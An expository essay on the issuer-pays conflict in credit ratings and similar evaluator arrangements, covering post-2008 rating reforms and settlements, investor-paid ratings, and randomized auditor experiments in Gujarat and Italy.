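New subprime deals nearly stopped in July 2007, and so did the fees agencies earned from rating them. Lucas (2023), in *Getting Rid of Issuer Pay Will Not Improve Credit Ratings*, treats the next two years as a test of what happens without issuer-pays incentives. Issuers had sold $509 billion of subprime mortgage bonds in 2006, but only $27 billion in the second half of 2007 and almost nothing in the two years after that. Sales of CDOs built from these bonds also collapsed. Lucas argues that S&P then had no commercial reason to keep inflated ratings and a strong reason to repair its reputation.

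S&P's ratings nevertheless stayed too high. In April 2008, analysts at UBS predicted that 292 of the 400 bonds in a set of subprime indices would lose at least part of their principal. S&P still rated 96 of the 292 investment grade, including 24 at AAA. More bonds eventually defaulted than UBS had predicted. In July, UBS named 257 bonds that it expected to lose all their principal. S&P rated 39 of them investment grade at the time, but all 257 later did lose all their principal. Lucas concludes that S&P's analysts lacked the skill to do better.

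S&P still had commercial reasons not to offend issuers, because many of them sold other kinds of debt. Efing and Hau found that agencies' favors to important clients fell to roughly their pre-boom level in 2007 and 2008 but did not disappear. S&P also had other reasons to delay a downgrade, which could force some investors to sell and could look like an admission that the original rating was wrong. The US Justice Department later sued S&P over its ratings, and the company settled for $1.5 billion in 2015.

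S&P also probably had people who could have been more careful. According to Griffin and colleagues, earlier research had found that the S&P staff who monitored existing CDOs used less favorable assumptions than the staff who rated new ones. S&P may have made poor use of the expertise it had.

Lucas's choice of benchmark also deserves some suspicion. He cites research under his own name for the UBS predictions, so he appears to be judging S&P by forecasts he helped write, and he chose them after they had proved largely right. This doesn't invalidate the comparison, though, because market prices were also very pessimistic. By April 2008, a buyer of protection on the BBB- indices had to pay 85 to 94% of the insured amount upfront.

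Lucas argues that issuer-pays, combined with rules that relied on ratings, let S&P make money for decades without being good at credit analysis, and that its skills declined as a result. He wants agencies to balance their income from issuers with income from research they sell to investors. His evidence therefore suggests that S&P would not have improved quickly if issuers had stopped paying, but it is weaker evidence that payment did not cause the original failure.

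### Why the blame does not divide into percentages

We cannot simply divide the failure into shares for payment, selection and error that add up to 100%, because the harm from each depends on the others. In Efing and Hau's study, a favored client gained roughly as much as if the agency had moved 5% of a deal from BBB to AAA. In the earlier example of 100 loans, removing a favor of this size would raise the cushion from 20% to 25% of the pool and cut the senior tranche's chance of a loss from 9.7% to 4.6%. But if house prices could not fall nationally, that chance would be effectively zero with either cushion, so the favor is dangerous only because the agency was also wrong about house prices.

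A 4.6% chance of loss is still far too high for a AAA security. Favors of the size researchers have measured could make a bad rating noticeably worse, but they are too small to explain the fall from AAA to junk unless the agencies also made a large error about house prices and correlation. Arrangers' choice among honest agencies probably explains even less, since both Moody's and S&P rated most AAA CDO debt by value. Arrangers' choice of loans may have mattered more if they filled their deals with loans whose risk the models underestimated, but no study here separates that practice from favoritism.

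The estimates of favoritism could also be too high if issuers simply chose agencies that already viewed their loans favorably. They could be too low if the agencies were lenient with every client, or if they neglected their data and models because issuers would pay for the ratings anyway. Comparing their ratings with those of an agency paid by investors could detect some of that general leniency, but none of these studies includes such an agency's ratings of the same mortgage securities.

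## What did the reforms after 2008 change?

In most cases the issuer still chooses and pays the rating agency, as before the crisis. Lawmakers and regulators mainly changed what outsiders can see and how the agencies run themselves. They came closest to taking the choice away from issuers in 2010, when the US Senate passed a plan for a board to choose the agency for mortgage securities and similar deals.

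The main measures, sorted by the four powers an issuer can hold over its evaluator, are:

| Power | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the agency | A board to assign agencies, which the SEC never set up | At least two agencies for each structured product; rotation for a small class of them |
| Paying the agency | Fees for preliminary reviews; a limit on revenue from one client | Fees based on the agency's costs |
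| Supplying the information | Deal data for agencies the issuer did not hire; publication of outside checks on the loans | Loan data for investors |
| Deciding what to publish | Rating histories and an explanation of each rating | Disclosure of every deal submitted for a preliminary review |

### Fees for a first look

Before the crisis, an agency that reviewed a mortgage deal and proposed a low rating could lose the job and most of the fee. In June 2008, the three largest agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, New York's attorney general, to charge for the preliminary review of a residential mortgage security whether or not the bank hired them to rate it. They also promised to disclose which deals they had reviewed, so that investors could tell when a bank had consulted an agency but not hired it.

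In theory, such fees reduce the reward for leniency but don't remove it, because the bank still chooses which agency rates its next deal. There was little chance to test this under the agreement, because banks had nearly stopped selling new subprime securities a year earlier.

An SEC rule from 2007 also bars an agency from rating a security at the request of anyone who provided 10% or more of its revenue in the previous year. This does little to restrain a large agency, because even an important client can provide far less than 10% of its revenue. In the boom, Moody's got 44% of its revenue from structured products, and twelve arrangers accounted for 80% of the subprime deals in the SEC's sample. If those arrangers had also provided 80% of Moody's structured-product revenue, each would have provided about 3% of its total revenue on average.

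Small agencies reach the limit on revenue from a single client much sooner. The SEC gave KBRA a temporary exemption, but refused one to Egan-Jones in March 2026. Egan-Jones (2026) said that a client had unexpectedly asked for many ratings late in 2025, and that it had fewer conflicts because most of its business came from investors. The company had a financial interest in the exemption, and investors who need a high rating to satisfy a regulator can also pressure an agency. But its argument about size is fair, because the rule most restricts the agencies that might compete with the big three.

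### Data for agencies that nobody hired

Before the crisis, an agency that wanted to challenge a rival's rating of a mortgage deal usually lacked the data to do it. In 2009 the SEC amended Rule 17g-5, its rule on conflicts of interest, to give other agencies access to the data. The hired agency now lists each structured deal it is rating on a password-protected website. The arranger promises that when it gives the hired agency information, it will post the same information on its own website at the same time. Any other registered agency can then use the data to produce an unsolicited rating.

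An agency that opens the data on ten or more deals in a year has to rate at least a tenth of them. If it looks at 50 deals, it must rate five. At $100,000 per rating, the illustrative cost used earlier, it would spend $500,000 with no issuer paying. It might gain a reputation for independence, but the banks whose deals it criticized could be its future clients.

Agencies seem to have issued few unsolicited ratings under the rule. SEC staff were considering changes to it in 2012, two years after it took effect. This result was fairly predictable, because the rule gives other agencies the information to contradict a generous rating but doesn't pay them to do so.

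In 2014, the SEC adopted another disclosure rule. Banks often hire outside firms to check the loans behind an asset-backed security, and the rule requires them to publish the findings and conclusions of any report from such a check. This helps investors more when the bank orders a thorough check than when it orders a narrow one.

### What investors can see

When an agency publishes a rating, it must also publish a form explaining it. According to the SEC's staff, the form identifies the version of the method used, the kinds and quality of the data, and how sensitive the rating is to the agency's assumptions. Someone responsible for the rating must sign an accompanying statement. Agencies also disclose their rating histories, which makes it easier for outsiders to compare their records.

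For a private rating, however, only those who receive the rating are entitled to the form. The form also reveals little about ratings shopping, because it covers a preliminary rating only if the agency publishes it. The SEC proposed making issuers disclose preliminary ratings they had obtained in private, but it dropped the proposal.

The European Union went further with its 2009 rules, which require an agency to disclose every structured product submitted to it for an initial review or a preliminary rating, even if the issuer then hires another agency. Lawmakers extended this requirement to other kinds of debt in 2013. Investors can use the disclosures to estimate how many agencies an issuer consulted, which they need to know to correct for ratings shopping. The estimate may be too low because the disclosures don't include informal approaches.

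### Two ratings and forced rotation in Europe

The EU's 2013 rules also limit an issuer's choice of agency. An issuer that wants a rating for a structured product must hire at least two agencies and consider hiring one with no more than 10% of the market. If it doesn't hire one that small, it must record that.

Publishing a second rating limits the inflation caused by ratings shopping if the agencies rate honestly. If they inflate ratings to win business, a second rating may only add false reassurance, as it apparently did for CDOs. Most CDOs already had ratings from both Moody's and S&P before the crisis, so requiring a second rating would have changed few of those deals.

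Rotation applies only to re-securitizations, which are securities made from tranches of earlier deals. An agency may rate one originator's re-securitizations for up to four years and must then stop for as long as the contract lasted, up to four years. An agency in its last year has no renewal to lose, so it has less reason to please the originator. But it can still hope to rate the originator's other debt, and its successor has to learn the deals from the beginning.

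The European Commission originally proposed rotation for a much wider range of issuers. The final version covers a class of securities that had almost disappeared after the crisis, and it exempts small agencies. It therefore provides little evidence about whether rotation works.

### A board to assign the agency

In May 2010 the Senate voted 64 to 35 for an amendment by Al Franken, a Democrat, and Roger Wicker, a Republican. It would have stopped issuers of structured products from choosing the agency that gave each product its first rating. The SEC's *Solicitation of Comment to Assist in Study on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2011) reprints the amendment's full text.

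The amendment directed the SEC to create a Credit Rating Agency Board within 180 days. The board would be a self-regulatory organization, meaning an industry body under government supervision. Investors would hold a majority of its seats, and issuers, agencies and independent members would each have at least one. Fees from the agencies would fund the board.

A rating under this system would have worked as follows:

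1. An agency applies to the board to become "qualified" for a category of products, such as mortgage securities, and describes its staff and technical capacity.
2. An issuer that wants a rating asks the board, because it may no longer ask an agency directly.
3. The board assigns a qualified agency, perhaps by lottery or rotation. It may not ask which agency the issuer prefers, or take that preference into account.
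4. The agency accepts, or refuses and explains why in writing. The SEC publishes the explanations once a year.
5. The issuer pays the agency a reasonable fee. Agencies set their own fees unless the board decides to regulate them.
6. The board evaluates each agency at least annually, considering how the rated securities performed, how accurate the ratings were compared with other agencies', and how well its methods worked. It can give accurate agencies more deals and inaccurate ones fewer.

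The plan therefore moved the choice of rating agency from the issuer to the board, but the issuer would still pay. This kept the main advantage of issuer-pays, which is that investors can read ratings for free. The issuer would also still supply the information, and the amendment did not say whether an issuer could withdraw a deal after a low rating, alter it slightly and ask the board again.

The plan could have greatly changed the market. In 2011, S&P, Moody's and Fitch accounted for about 94% of outstanding ratings of structured products, and the other five agencies registered to rate them accounted for the rest. An equal lottery among all eight would have given the big three only 37.5% of first ratings. It would also have sent complicated deals to agencies that had rated almost none, so the board would first have had to decide which agencies were qualified.

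### Objections to the board

Critics argued that an agency assigned work by lottery has little reason to do it well. To address this, the amendment would have rewarded accuracy with more assignments, but the board, like investors, would have struggled to tell a careless agency from an unlucky one. In a calm market, the board might have had to rely on its judgment of an agency's methods and on feedback from large investors, some of whom want high ratings for regulatory reasons.

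The SEC's staff raised a different objection, that shopping could continue because the amendment let an issuer buy further ratings after the assigned one. If the assigned agency gave a tranche BBB and the issuer then found another agency that gave it an A, an investor whose rules accept either rating could rely on the A. But the issuer would have to state which rating came from the assigned agency, and it would be illegal to present the other as the assigned one. An investor who wanted an opinion from an agency the issuer had not picked could therefore still identify it, so the objection shows a limit of the plan but is not a reason to think it would fail.

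The staff also worried that agencies might decline to take part, and that the system might leave the market much as it was. If only the big three applied, each deal would still go to one of them. But they would have less reason to compete by being lenient, since leniency would no longer win them the first rating.

DBRS, a smaller agency with about 3% of outstanding structured ratings, thought central assignment was unnecessary and inappropriate, and called the qualified agencies an "elite cadre." It might have gained business from a lottery, so it was not simply defending a large market share. But it might also have expected the board to favor its bigger rivals.

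Congress also worried that investors would treat an assigned rating as the government's own, so the amendment required a disclaimer on each rating. Investors might well have ignored it, as many seem to have ignored how little official recognition meant before 2008.

### Why the SEC never set up the board

In the final version of the Dodd-Frank Act, settled in July 2010, the House and Senate replaced the board with an order to study it. After the study, the SEC was to create a system in which issuers of structured products could not choose the agency for their first rating, using the Senate's design unless it found a better one. But under the law, as FindLaw reproduces it, the SEC was to act "as the Commission determines is necessary or appropriate", so it could choose to do nothing.

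The SEC asked for public comments in May 2011, with 120 days to respond. It wanted evidence on how issuer payment affected ratings, and comparisons of the board with several alternatives. One was the "user-pay" model, in which anyone who held a rated security or relied on a rating in a contract would have to pay the agency, and auditors would check that they did. Requiring every user to pay would solve the free-rider problem, but auditors would have to find all of them.

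The SEC staff finished the study in December 2012, five months after it was due. The *Report to Congress on Assigned Credit Ratings* (2012) opens with a notice that the Commission itself had expressed no view on the findings. According to the law firm Orrick, the staff examined three options: an assignment system, changes to the data-sharing program under Rule 17g-5, and other ways to pay agencies. The staff recommended none of them and instead proposed a roundtable, which the SEC held on May 14, 2013.

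The SEC did not adopt an assignment rule afterward. I know of no formal decision to reject the board, and the simplest explanation is that the law let the SEC do nothing without having to show that issuers should keep choosing their rating agencies. The staff also had doubts, and the agencies objected. The absence of a rule is therefore poor evidence that assignment would have failed.

### Controls inside the agencies

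Congress and the SEC put more effort into regulating the agencies' internal conduct. Under rules that implement Dodd-Frank, nobody who helps determine a rating may take part in sales or let sales considerations influence the rating. Agencies must have independent directors, a compliance officer and documented internal controls. If an analyst leaves to work for an issuer, the agency may have to review the analyst's earlier ratings and correct any that the conflict influenced.

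Several of the rules address failures described earlier. When an agency makes a major change to its method, it must apply the change not only to new deals but also, within a reasonable time, to its existing ratings. It must also record why it gave an asset-backed security a rating materially different from the one its model implied. S&P would now have to record its reasons for large upward adjustments like those it made for CDOs. Examiners could see that record, but investors might not.

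The SEC's staff examine each agency every year but do not judge its methods, so an agency that consistently applies a weak model can pass. Analysts also still know which banks bring in the most business, despite the ban on sales talk.

Examiners also depend on complete records, since much of what we know about pressure during the boom comes from messages the agencies kept. In September 2024 the SEC settled cases against six agencies, including the big three, for failing to keep electronic messages that discussed ratings.

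### Ratings in the law, and liability for bad ones

Dodd-Frank also tried to reduce the official demand for ratings. It required every federal agency to replace the ratings used in its rules with its own standard of creditworthiness, as UNSW's *SEC Report on Review of Reliance on Credit Ratings* explains. National banks, for example, now have to judge for themselves whether a bond's issuer can meet its commitments. Private contracts and insurance regulation still refer to ratings.

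Congress had less success when it tried to make agencies liable for ratings in prospectuses, the documents that describe a security to investors. An expert whose opinion appears in a prospectus must consent and can then be sued if the opinion is misleading. Dodd-Frank ended the agencies' long-standing exemption from this rule in July 2010. The large agencies refused their consent, but SEC rules required prospectuses for many publicly sold asset-backed securities to disclose the ratings, so issuers could not go ahead.

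Within days, the SEC's staff told Ford's finance company that they would not recommend enforcement if it left the ratings out. They later extended this assurance indefinitely. The market reopened, and the agencies avoided the new liability.

Another provision, which survived, lets investors who sue an agency for fraud argue that it knowingly or recklessly failed to investigate the facts it relied on. The EU's 2013 rules let investors claim damages if an agency breaks certain rules intentionally or through gross negligence and the violation affects a rating. In both cases, investors have to prove much more than that the rating was wrong.

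### The settlements with S&P and Moody's

S&P settled the main government case over its mortgage ratings in February 2015. It paid $1.375 billion to the Justice Department, 19 states and the District of Columbia, and another $125 million to CalPERS, California's public pension fund. S&P did not admit breaking the law, but it acknowledged in a signed statement of facts that concern for its business relationships had influenced decisions about updating its models, even though it had promised investors independent ratings. It also withdrew its claim that the government had sued in retaliation for S&P's downgrade of American debt in 2011.

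In January 2017, Moody's agreed to pay about $864 million to settle with the Justice Department, 21 states and the District of Columbia. It did not admit liability, but it acknowledged that it had used a more lenient standard than its published one for some AAA mortgage securities without announcing this to the market. Moody's also promised to keep its analysts out of commercial discussions and to have its chief executive certify compliance.

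These statements support the earlier evidence that commercial pressure affected the models, at least at S&P. They are less useful for measuring the effect, because lawyers negotiated the wording and neither case went to trial.

The Justice Department said S&P's payment to the governments exceeded its profits from rating mortgage securities and CDOs from 2002 to 2007. However, a penalty equal to the profit deters only an agency that is certain to be caught. If the chance of being caught is one in two, the penalty has to be twice the profit. Most of the managers who had earned bonuses in the boom paid none of S&P's penalty.

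### Did the ratings improve?

There is some evidence that agencies became stricter without becoming more accurate. *Impact of the Dodd-Frank Act on Credit Ratings* (Dimitrov, Palia and Tang, 2015) compared corporate bond ratings from before and after the Act. Afterward, agencies gave lower ratings and more false warnings, meaning low ratings for companies that did not default. Investors also learned less from their downgrades. We might expect this from an agency that fears blame for ratings that are too high but not for ratings that are too low. The comparison cannot fully separate the Act's effects from those of other changes after the crisis.

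Rating agencies can still favor particular clients even if they give lower ratings on average. In *Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?*, Herpfer and Maturana tested for this favoritism using corporate loans whose interest rate depends on the borrower's rating. Under Disney's 2005 credit line, for example, a downgrade from A+ to A would have cost the company nothing, but one from A to A- would have raised its rate by a hundredth of a percentage point, or $225,000 a year on the full $2.25 billion. The median cost of a downgrade in their sample was $520,000 a year.

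This cost should matter little to agencies if they care only about credit risk. Herpfer and Maturana found that when it was one standard deviation higher, the chance of a downgrade in a given quarter was 0.67 percentage points (26%) lower, or about 19 in 1,000 borrowers rather than 26. When agencies did downgrade, they took longer. The effect was stronger for their most profitable clients and where the agency's own rating determined the interest rate.

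Companies that expect to do well might choose loans with steep penalties for a downgrade, which could produce the same pattern. To address this, Herpfer and Maturana compared each loan with itself as the cost of the next downgrade changed. They also found the effect among companies hit by a collapse in commodity prices, which a borrower could hardly hide from an agency. This is unusually good evidence of favoritism in the ratings of ordinary companies, which the agencies had claimed were free of the mistakes they made with mortgages.

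The banks that made these loans protected themselves by charging more interest when a downgrade would be costly, which suggests that they knew about the problem. They were also more likely to sell such loans, and sold them faster. The mutual funds and other investors who bought the loans demanded much less extra interest, so the harm may have fallen mainly on the people least able to judge the problem.

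The settlements did not visibly weaken the effect that Herpfer and Maturana measured, which stayed about the same from 2001 to 2016. That period includes only about two years after the SEC's main Dodd-Frank rules began to take effect in November 2014, so the finding is weak evidence about what the internal controls might achieve over a longer time. It is stronger evidence against the idea that the crisis or the threat of lawsuits had frightened the agencies into independence.

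### Who rates and who pays now

Issuers of mortgage securities have more agencies to choose from than before. In the first half of 2024, Fitch rated 63% by value of the new American mortgage securities that the SEC's staff counted, DBRS 46%, KBRA 42%, S&P 15% and Moody's 13%. The shares add up to more than 100% because more than one agency rated many of the deals. S&P and Moody's kept their lead in securities backed by corporate loans.

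The SEC concedes that the costs its rules impose may keep small agencies out, but DBRS and KBRA still grew. Their growth has reduced the largest agencies' dominance in this market, but it gives issuers more opinions to shop among. The market shares alone don't show whether issuers moved to agencies with better methods or to more lenient ones.

In its January 2025 report, the staff still calls issuer-pay the agencies' "primary business model". In 2026 Egan-Jones, whose clients are mostly investors, described payment by issuers as "the overwhelming majority model". But investors increasingly order and pay for ratings, often private ones, and insurance regulators have begun to acquire powers to challenge these ratings.

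## Are evaluators more accurate when someone else chooses and pays them?

For four years in the early 1970s, issuers paid Moody's while investors paid S&P, and the two agencies rated many of the same bonds. Economists have used this overlap to measure how payment affects ratings. They have also compared today's large agencies with one that investors pay, and studied what happened when governments stopped factories or towns from choosing their own auditors. The clearest result comes from factories in India, where a second inspector can measure a factory's pollution a few days after the first.

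### When S&P began charging issuers

Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012), in *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?*, compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's until S&P began charging issuers in July 1974, then rose until the two no longer differed. A recession or a change in the kinds of bonds on sale should have affected both agencies' ratings, so neither is a likely explanation.

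The rise was modest, averaging about a fifth of a rating category according to Jiang and colleagues. They estimate that it lowered the issuer's interest rate by about a tenth of a percentage point, saving the issuer $51,000 a year, which implies a bond of about $51 million. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds whose issuers probably paid higher fees or had more to gain from a better rating.

Higher ratings can be more accurate if the old ones were too low, and *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) interprets the same events this way. An agency with a contract to rate a company can more easily get confidential information from it. In the study, more optimistic ratings from the issuer-paid agency predicted higher profits. Agencies that adopted issuer-pay also became more accurate and timely at predicting default, relative to those that investors still paid.

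Both findings may be right if companies tell S&P's analysts mostly good news. The analysts could then separate strong BBB companies from weak ones, so their ratings would predict defaults better. But they would hear too little bad news, so their ratings would be too high on average. The link with fees suggests that S&P was also favoring clients, although the issuers that paid the most might have had more to tell an analyst. The 1974 switch is good evidence that ratings rise when issuers start to pay, but it doesn't show whether ratings become less accurate.

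### An agency that investors pay

Egan-Jones gets most of its business from investors, so researchers often compare its ratings with those of the large issuer-paid agencies to test whether payment by investors is enough to make ratings more accurate. Qin and Zhou (2025), in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, compared its corporate bond ratings with those of three issuer-paid agencies and found no consistent advantage. S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones. Fitch was more lenient than Egan-Jones, and its accuracy was similar or lower.

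Comparing S&P with Egan-Jones doesn't isolate the effect of who pays, because S&P is much larger and sees confidential forecasts, while Egan-Jones has relied on public information. S&P could favor its clients and still be more accurate because it knows more.

Badoer, Demiroglu and James (2019), in *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice*, looked for favoritism where S&P and Egan-Jones disagreed. Among companies with the same S&P rating, those that Egan-Jones rated lower were riskier and defaulted more often than those on which the agencies agreed. But companies that Egan-Jones rated higher did not default significantly less often. If S&P's mistakes were not due to favoritism, we would expect Egan-Jones's higher ratings to predict fewer defaults, just as its lower ratings predicted more.

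Part of this asymmetry could be statistical, because a fall in an already low default rate is hard to detect. Suppose 2% of companies default when the agencies agree, and each group contains 1,000 companies. A doubling to 4% would be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but a halving to 1% would not.

Badoer and colleagues have other evidence that is harder to explain this way. S&P was more likely to give a higher rating than Egan-Jones when a company issued bonds frequently or was close to the line between investment grade and junk. When brokerage firms merged or closed, some companies were followed by fewer stock analysts, for reasons unrelated to the companies' debts. S&P then became more likely to rate those companies higher than Egan-Jones did, presumably because fewer outsiders could notice an inflated rating. James had worked for S&P as a paid expert in litigation, but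 this is little reason to distrust results that are unfavorable to S&P.

Researchers disagree about whether investors allow for the inflated ratings. Badoer and colleagues found that investors demanded higher yields when S&P's rating was above Egan-Jones's. In an earlier paper, Strobl and Xia also concluded that S&P inflated ratings, but they found no evidence that yields reflected its incentives to do so. Egan-Jones quotes this result in *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*, its page of research excerpts, though the company has an obvious interest in which studies it displays.

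### Does a second opinion discipline the first?

An investor-paid agency may improve issuer-paid ratings even if its own are no better, because investors can compare the two. In *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, Xia (2014) compared S&P's ratings of each company before and after Egan-Jones, an investor-paid agency, began to cover it. S&P's ratings became more responsive to changes in credit risk. According to a CFA Institute digest of the same title (2014), the market also reacted more strongly to S&P's rating changes.

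Badoer and colleagues found a similar pattern. After Egan-Jones started covering a company, S&P was more likely to move its rating toward Egan-Jones's if S&P had been more optimistic. Egan-Jones's ratings did not show this pattern.

These results contrast with Becker and Milbourn's study, in which Fitch's growth seemed to make the other agencies' ratings less informative. An issuer could take its business to Fitch for a better grade, but it gained nothing by threatening to leave S&P for Egan-Jones. A rival may therefore improve ratings if it can expose inflated ones but can't compete for the issuer's fee.

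Fear of embarrassment may be only part of the reason S&P produced better ratings. Egan-Jones presumably starts covering companies when its clients become interested in them, and S&P's analysts may start following them more closely for the same reason. Li (2025), in *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Managerial Information Disclosure*, found that companies voluntarily disclosed more bad news after Egan-Jones began to rate them, so S&P may also have had better information.

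### Fast ratings and stable ratings

Defenders of issuer-pay can object that the two kinds of agency serve different purposes. A bond trader wants to hear about trouble quickly and can tolerate a few false alarms. An insurer whose rules depend on ratings may have to sell a bond after a downgrade, so an agency that downgrades the bond in March and restores its rating in June can cost the insurer money, even if both changes were reasonable at the time.

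The agencies' behavior partly fits this account. Qin and Zhou found that Egan-Jones changes its ratings more often than the three issuer-paid agencies, which behave much like one another. They also found that it makes fewer downgrades of several notches at once but is more likely to reverse a change. Egan-Jones will therefore look better than its rivals if a comparison counts only how early an agency spots trouble, and worse if it counts only reversals.

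However, the objection doesn't explain why S&P was more generous to companies that brought it more business. Egan-Jones and S&P also describe their ratings similarly, as estimates of default risk over the whole business cycle, so investors might reasonably expect them to agree more often.

*Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes preliminary evidence that investor-paid ratings are also biased, toward what investors prefer, although scrutiny from a company's other investors can counteract this. This makes it hard to learn from Egan-Jones what an agency with no stake in the rating would do.

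### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Researchers came closer to that ideal in a study of industrial pollution in the Indian state of Gujarat. Since 1996, the state's High Court had required factories with high pollution potential to commission a yearly environmental audit. Each factory hired and paid its own auditor. The auditor visited in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the factory's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the factory and the state's pollution regulator.

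The regulator, the auditors and the factories all told researchers that the audit reports were unreliable, even though the rules looked strict. An audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could revoke a dishonest auditor's certificate. Factories paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, while an honest audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees. Some auditors had probably not taken all the measurements they reported.

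Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator to test a different system for two years, 2009 and 2010. Their sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. A random draw left 240 of them under the old rules. For the other 233, the researchers made four changes:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it.
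- They paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool, whatever it reported.
- Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, using the same methods at the same places in the plant. Half of these back-checks took place within 10 days of the audit. Auditors knew the odds but did not know which readings the colleges would repeat.
- In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The most accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000. The average stayed at 45,000.

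Near the end of the second year, the researchers also ordered unannounced back-checks at some of the plants that were under the old rules. They did not use them to reward or punish anyone. The back-checks let the researchers compare what auditors reported under each system with what a second team measured.

| Share of readings | Plant chose and paid its auditor | Auditor assigned and paid centrally |
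|---|---|---|
| Within the legal limit, according to auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Dust readings just below the limit, according to back-checks | 19% | 14% |

The reforms cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Under the old rules, auditors cheated by reporting dust readings that were low enough to comply but not so low that they looked suspicious. They placed nearly three quarters of plants between 75% and 100% of the limit, while the back-checks found only a fifth of plants there. Assigned auditors still reported too many readings in this range.

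The comparison is weakened because plants knew when the auditor was coming but not when the back-checker was. A plant could run its filters properly on audit day, and an honest auditor would then report less pollution than the back-checker. But this probably wouldn't explain why so many readings were just below the limit. The 29% may also not be exact for all plants under the old rules, because the researchers chose which of these plants to back-check partly to cover auditors who worked under both systems.

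### The same auditors under both systems

The auditors who volunteered for the new system might have been more honest to begin with, which would make the reforms look more effective than they were. Duflo and colleagues could test this because some audit firms worked for both groups of plants at once. Nine of the 42 firms did so in the first year, and 15 of 34 in the second.

The same audit firms reported differently depending on who had hired them. When Duflo and colleagues compared each firm only with itself, its readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants it was assigned to than at plants that had chosen it. The difference across all auditors was 15 points, so the arrival of better auditors does not explain the result. The within-firm estimate is less certain when they compare readings with back-checks, because fewer readings had one. Across all auditors,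 the reforms reduced the underreporting of pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, from 0.30 under the old rules. Within firms, the estimated reduction was 0.15, which is not statistically significant.

An auditor can apparently be dishonest for one client and fairly honest for another in the same month. A regulator may therefore get more accurate reports by changing the terms of auditors' work than by looking for honest auditors.

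### Did the factories pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at the plants with assigned auditors. Most of the reduction was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant. A few extremely dirty plants under the old rules account for some of the difference. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings lowers the estimate to 0.11, which is barely significant.

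The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the cleanup happened mainly at the dirtiest plants. We would expect this, since an accurate report was dangerous mainly to the worst polluters. The regulator threatened to close a plant or cut off its utilities in fewer than 10% of cases where pollution was under one and a half times the limit, but in more than 70% of cases where it was more than ten times the limit.

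Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the reforms cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, but they warn that these figures depend on strong assumptions. Two years may also be too short to judge the system, since auditors and back-checkers could eventually collude.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The experiment cannot separate the effects of assigning auditors, paying them from a central pool and checking their readings, because every plant in the reformed group got all of the changes together. Duflo and colleagues write that their sample was too small to test each change separately, and they doubt that the changes would work alone. If plants could still pick their auditors, lenient auditors would attract clients even if they were paid from a central pool. If nobody checked the readings, a plant could bribe its assigned auditor.

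The reform also raised the fee from about 24,000 rupees to 45,000, but the extra money alone is a poor explanation for the auditors' greater accuracy. Duflo and colleagues estimate that taking real measurements cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than inventing them, while the fee rose by only 21,000. On average, an auditor who cared only about that year's money would have made more by taking the higher fee and still inventing numbers.

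Assigned auditors could earn a bonus for accuracy only from the second year, which provides some evidence of the bonus's separate effect. At the start of that year, the pollution they reported jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other group. This suggests that the bonus helped, but something else might have changed at the same time. The bonus was not responsible for the whole improvement, because assigned auditors had reported higher pollution from the start of the first year.

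The evidence on back-checks is weaker. Late in the experiment, some auditors learned that the colleges had begun to check plants that still chose and paid their own auditors. These auditors' reports on other such plants then became more accurate, which suggests that the risk of a check improved accuracy even under that arrangement.

The researchers also tested whether more government inspections would have the same effect. According to *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), the project's final report, retired regulatory staff roughly doubled inspections at a randomly chosen half of the plants, from two a year to four. Officials cited these plants for more violations, but pollution did not fall significantly. These results were preliminary and concern checks on factories, not on auditors.

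### Random auditors for Italian towns

A reform in Italy separates choosing from paying more clearly. Towns used to choose the accountants who audited their budgets, but under a law passed in 2011, the Interior Ministry's local offices draw the names at random from a list. The auditors' tasks and pay rules stayed the same. The US Senate's proposed ratings board would have made a similar change for mortgage securities.

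The new system reached each town when its current auditor's three-year term ran out, so some towns got a randomly assigned auditor up to three years before others for reasons unrelated to their finances. *From Lapdogs to Watchdogs* (Vannutelli 2022) compares the two groups. Under random assignment, the share of auditors who lived in the town they audited soon fell from 31% to less than 1%, and the share who got a second term fell from 57% to 1%. Towns with random auditors increased their budget surpluses by 8% and debt repayments by 9%. They did this mostly by collecting more property tax without raising the rate, and the effect was larger where more buildings had gone undeclared.

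Random assignment also ended an auditor's hope of reappointment, and that may have mattered as much as the random selection itself. Vannutelli found larger improvements in towns whose last chosen auditor was in a first term, and could still be reappointed, than in towns whose auditor was in a second. She calls this evidence suggestive. A regulator might therefore get some of the benefit just by forbidding reappointment.

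Barone, Conti and colleagues (2020), in *Auditors' Conflict of Interest*, studied the same reform and found that reported surpluses fell. They also consider this a success, because they think the new auditors stopped towns from exaggerating their finances. They tested this with Benford's law, which predicts how often each digit comes first in many sets of genuine numbers. After the reform, the accounts of towns in central and southern Italy fitted the law better, which suggests less manipulation. They found no such change across the country as a whole.

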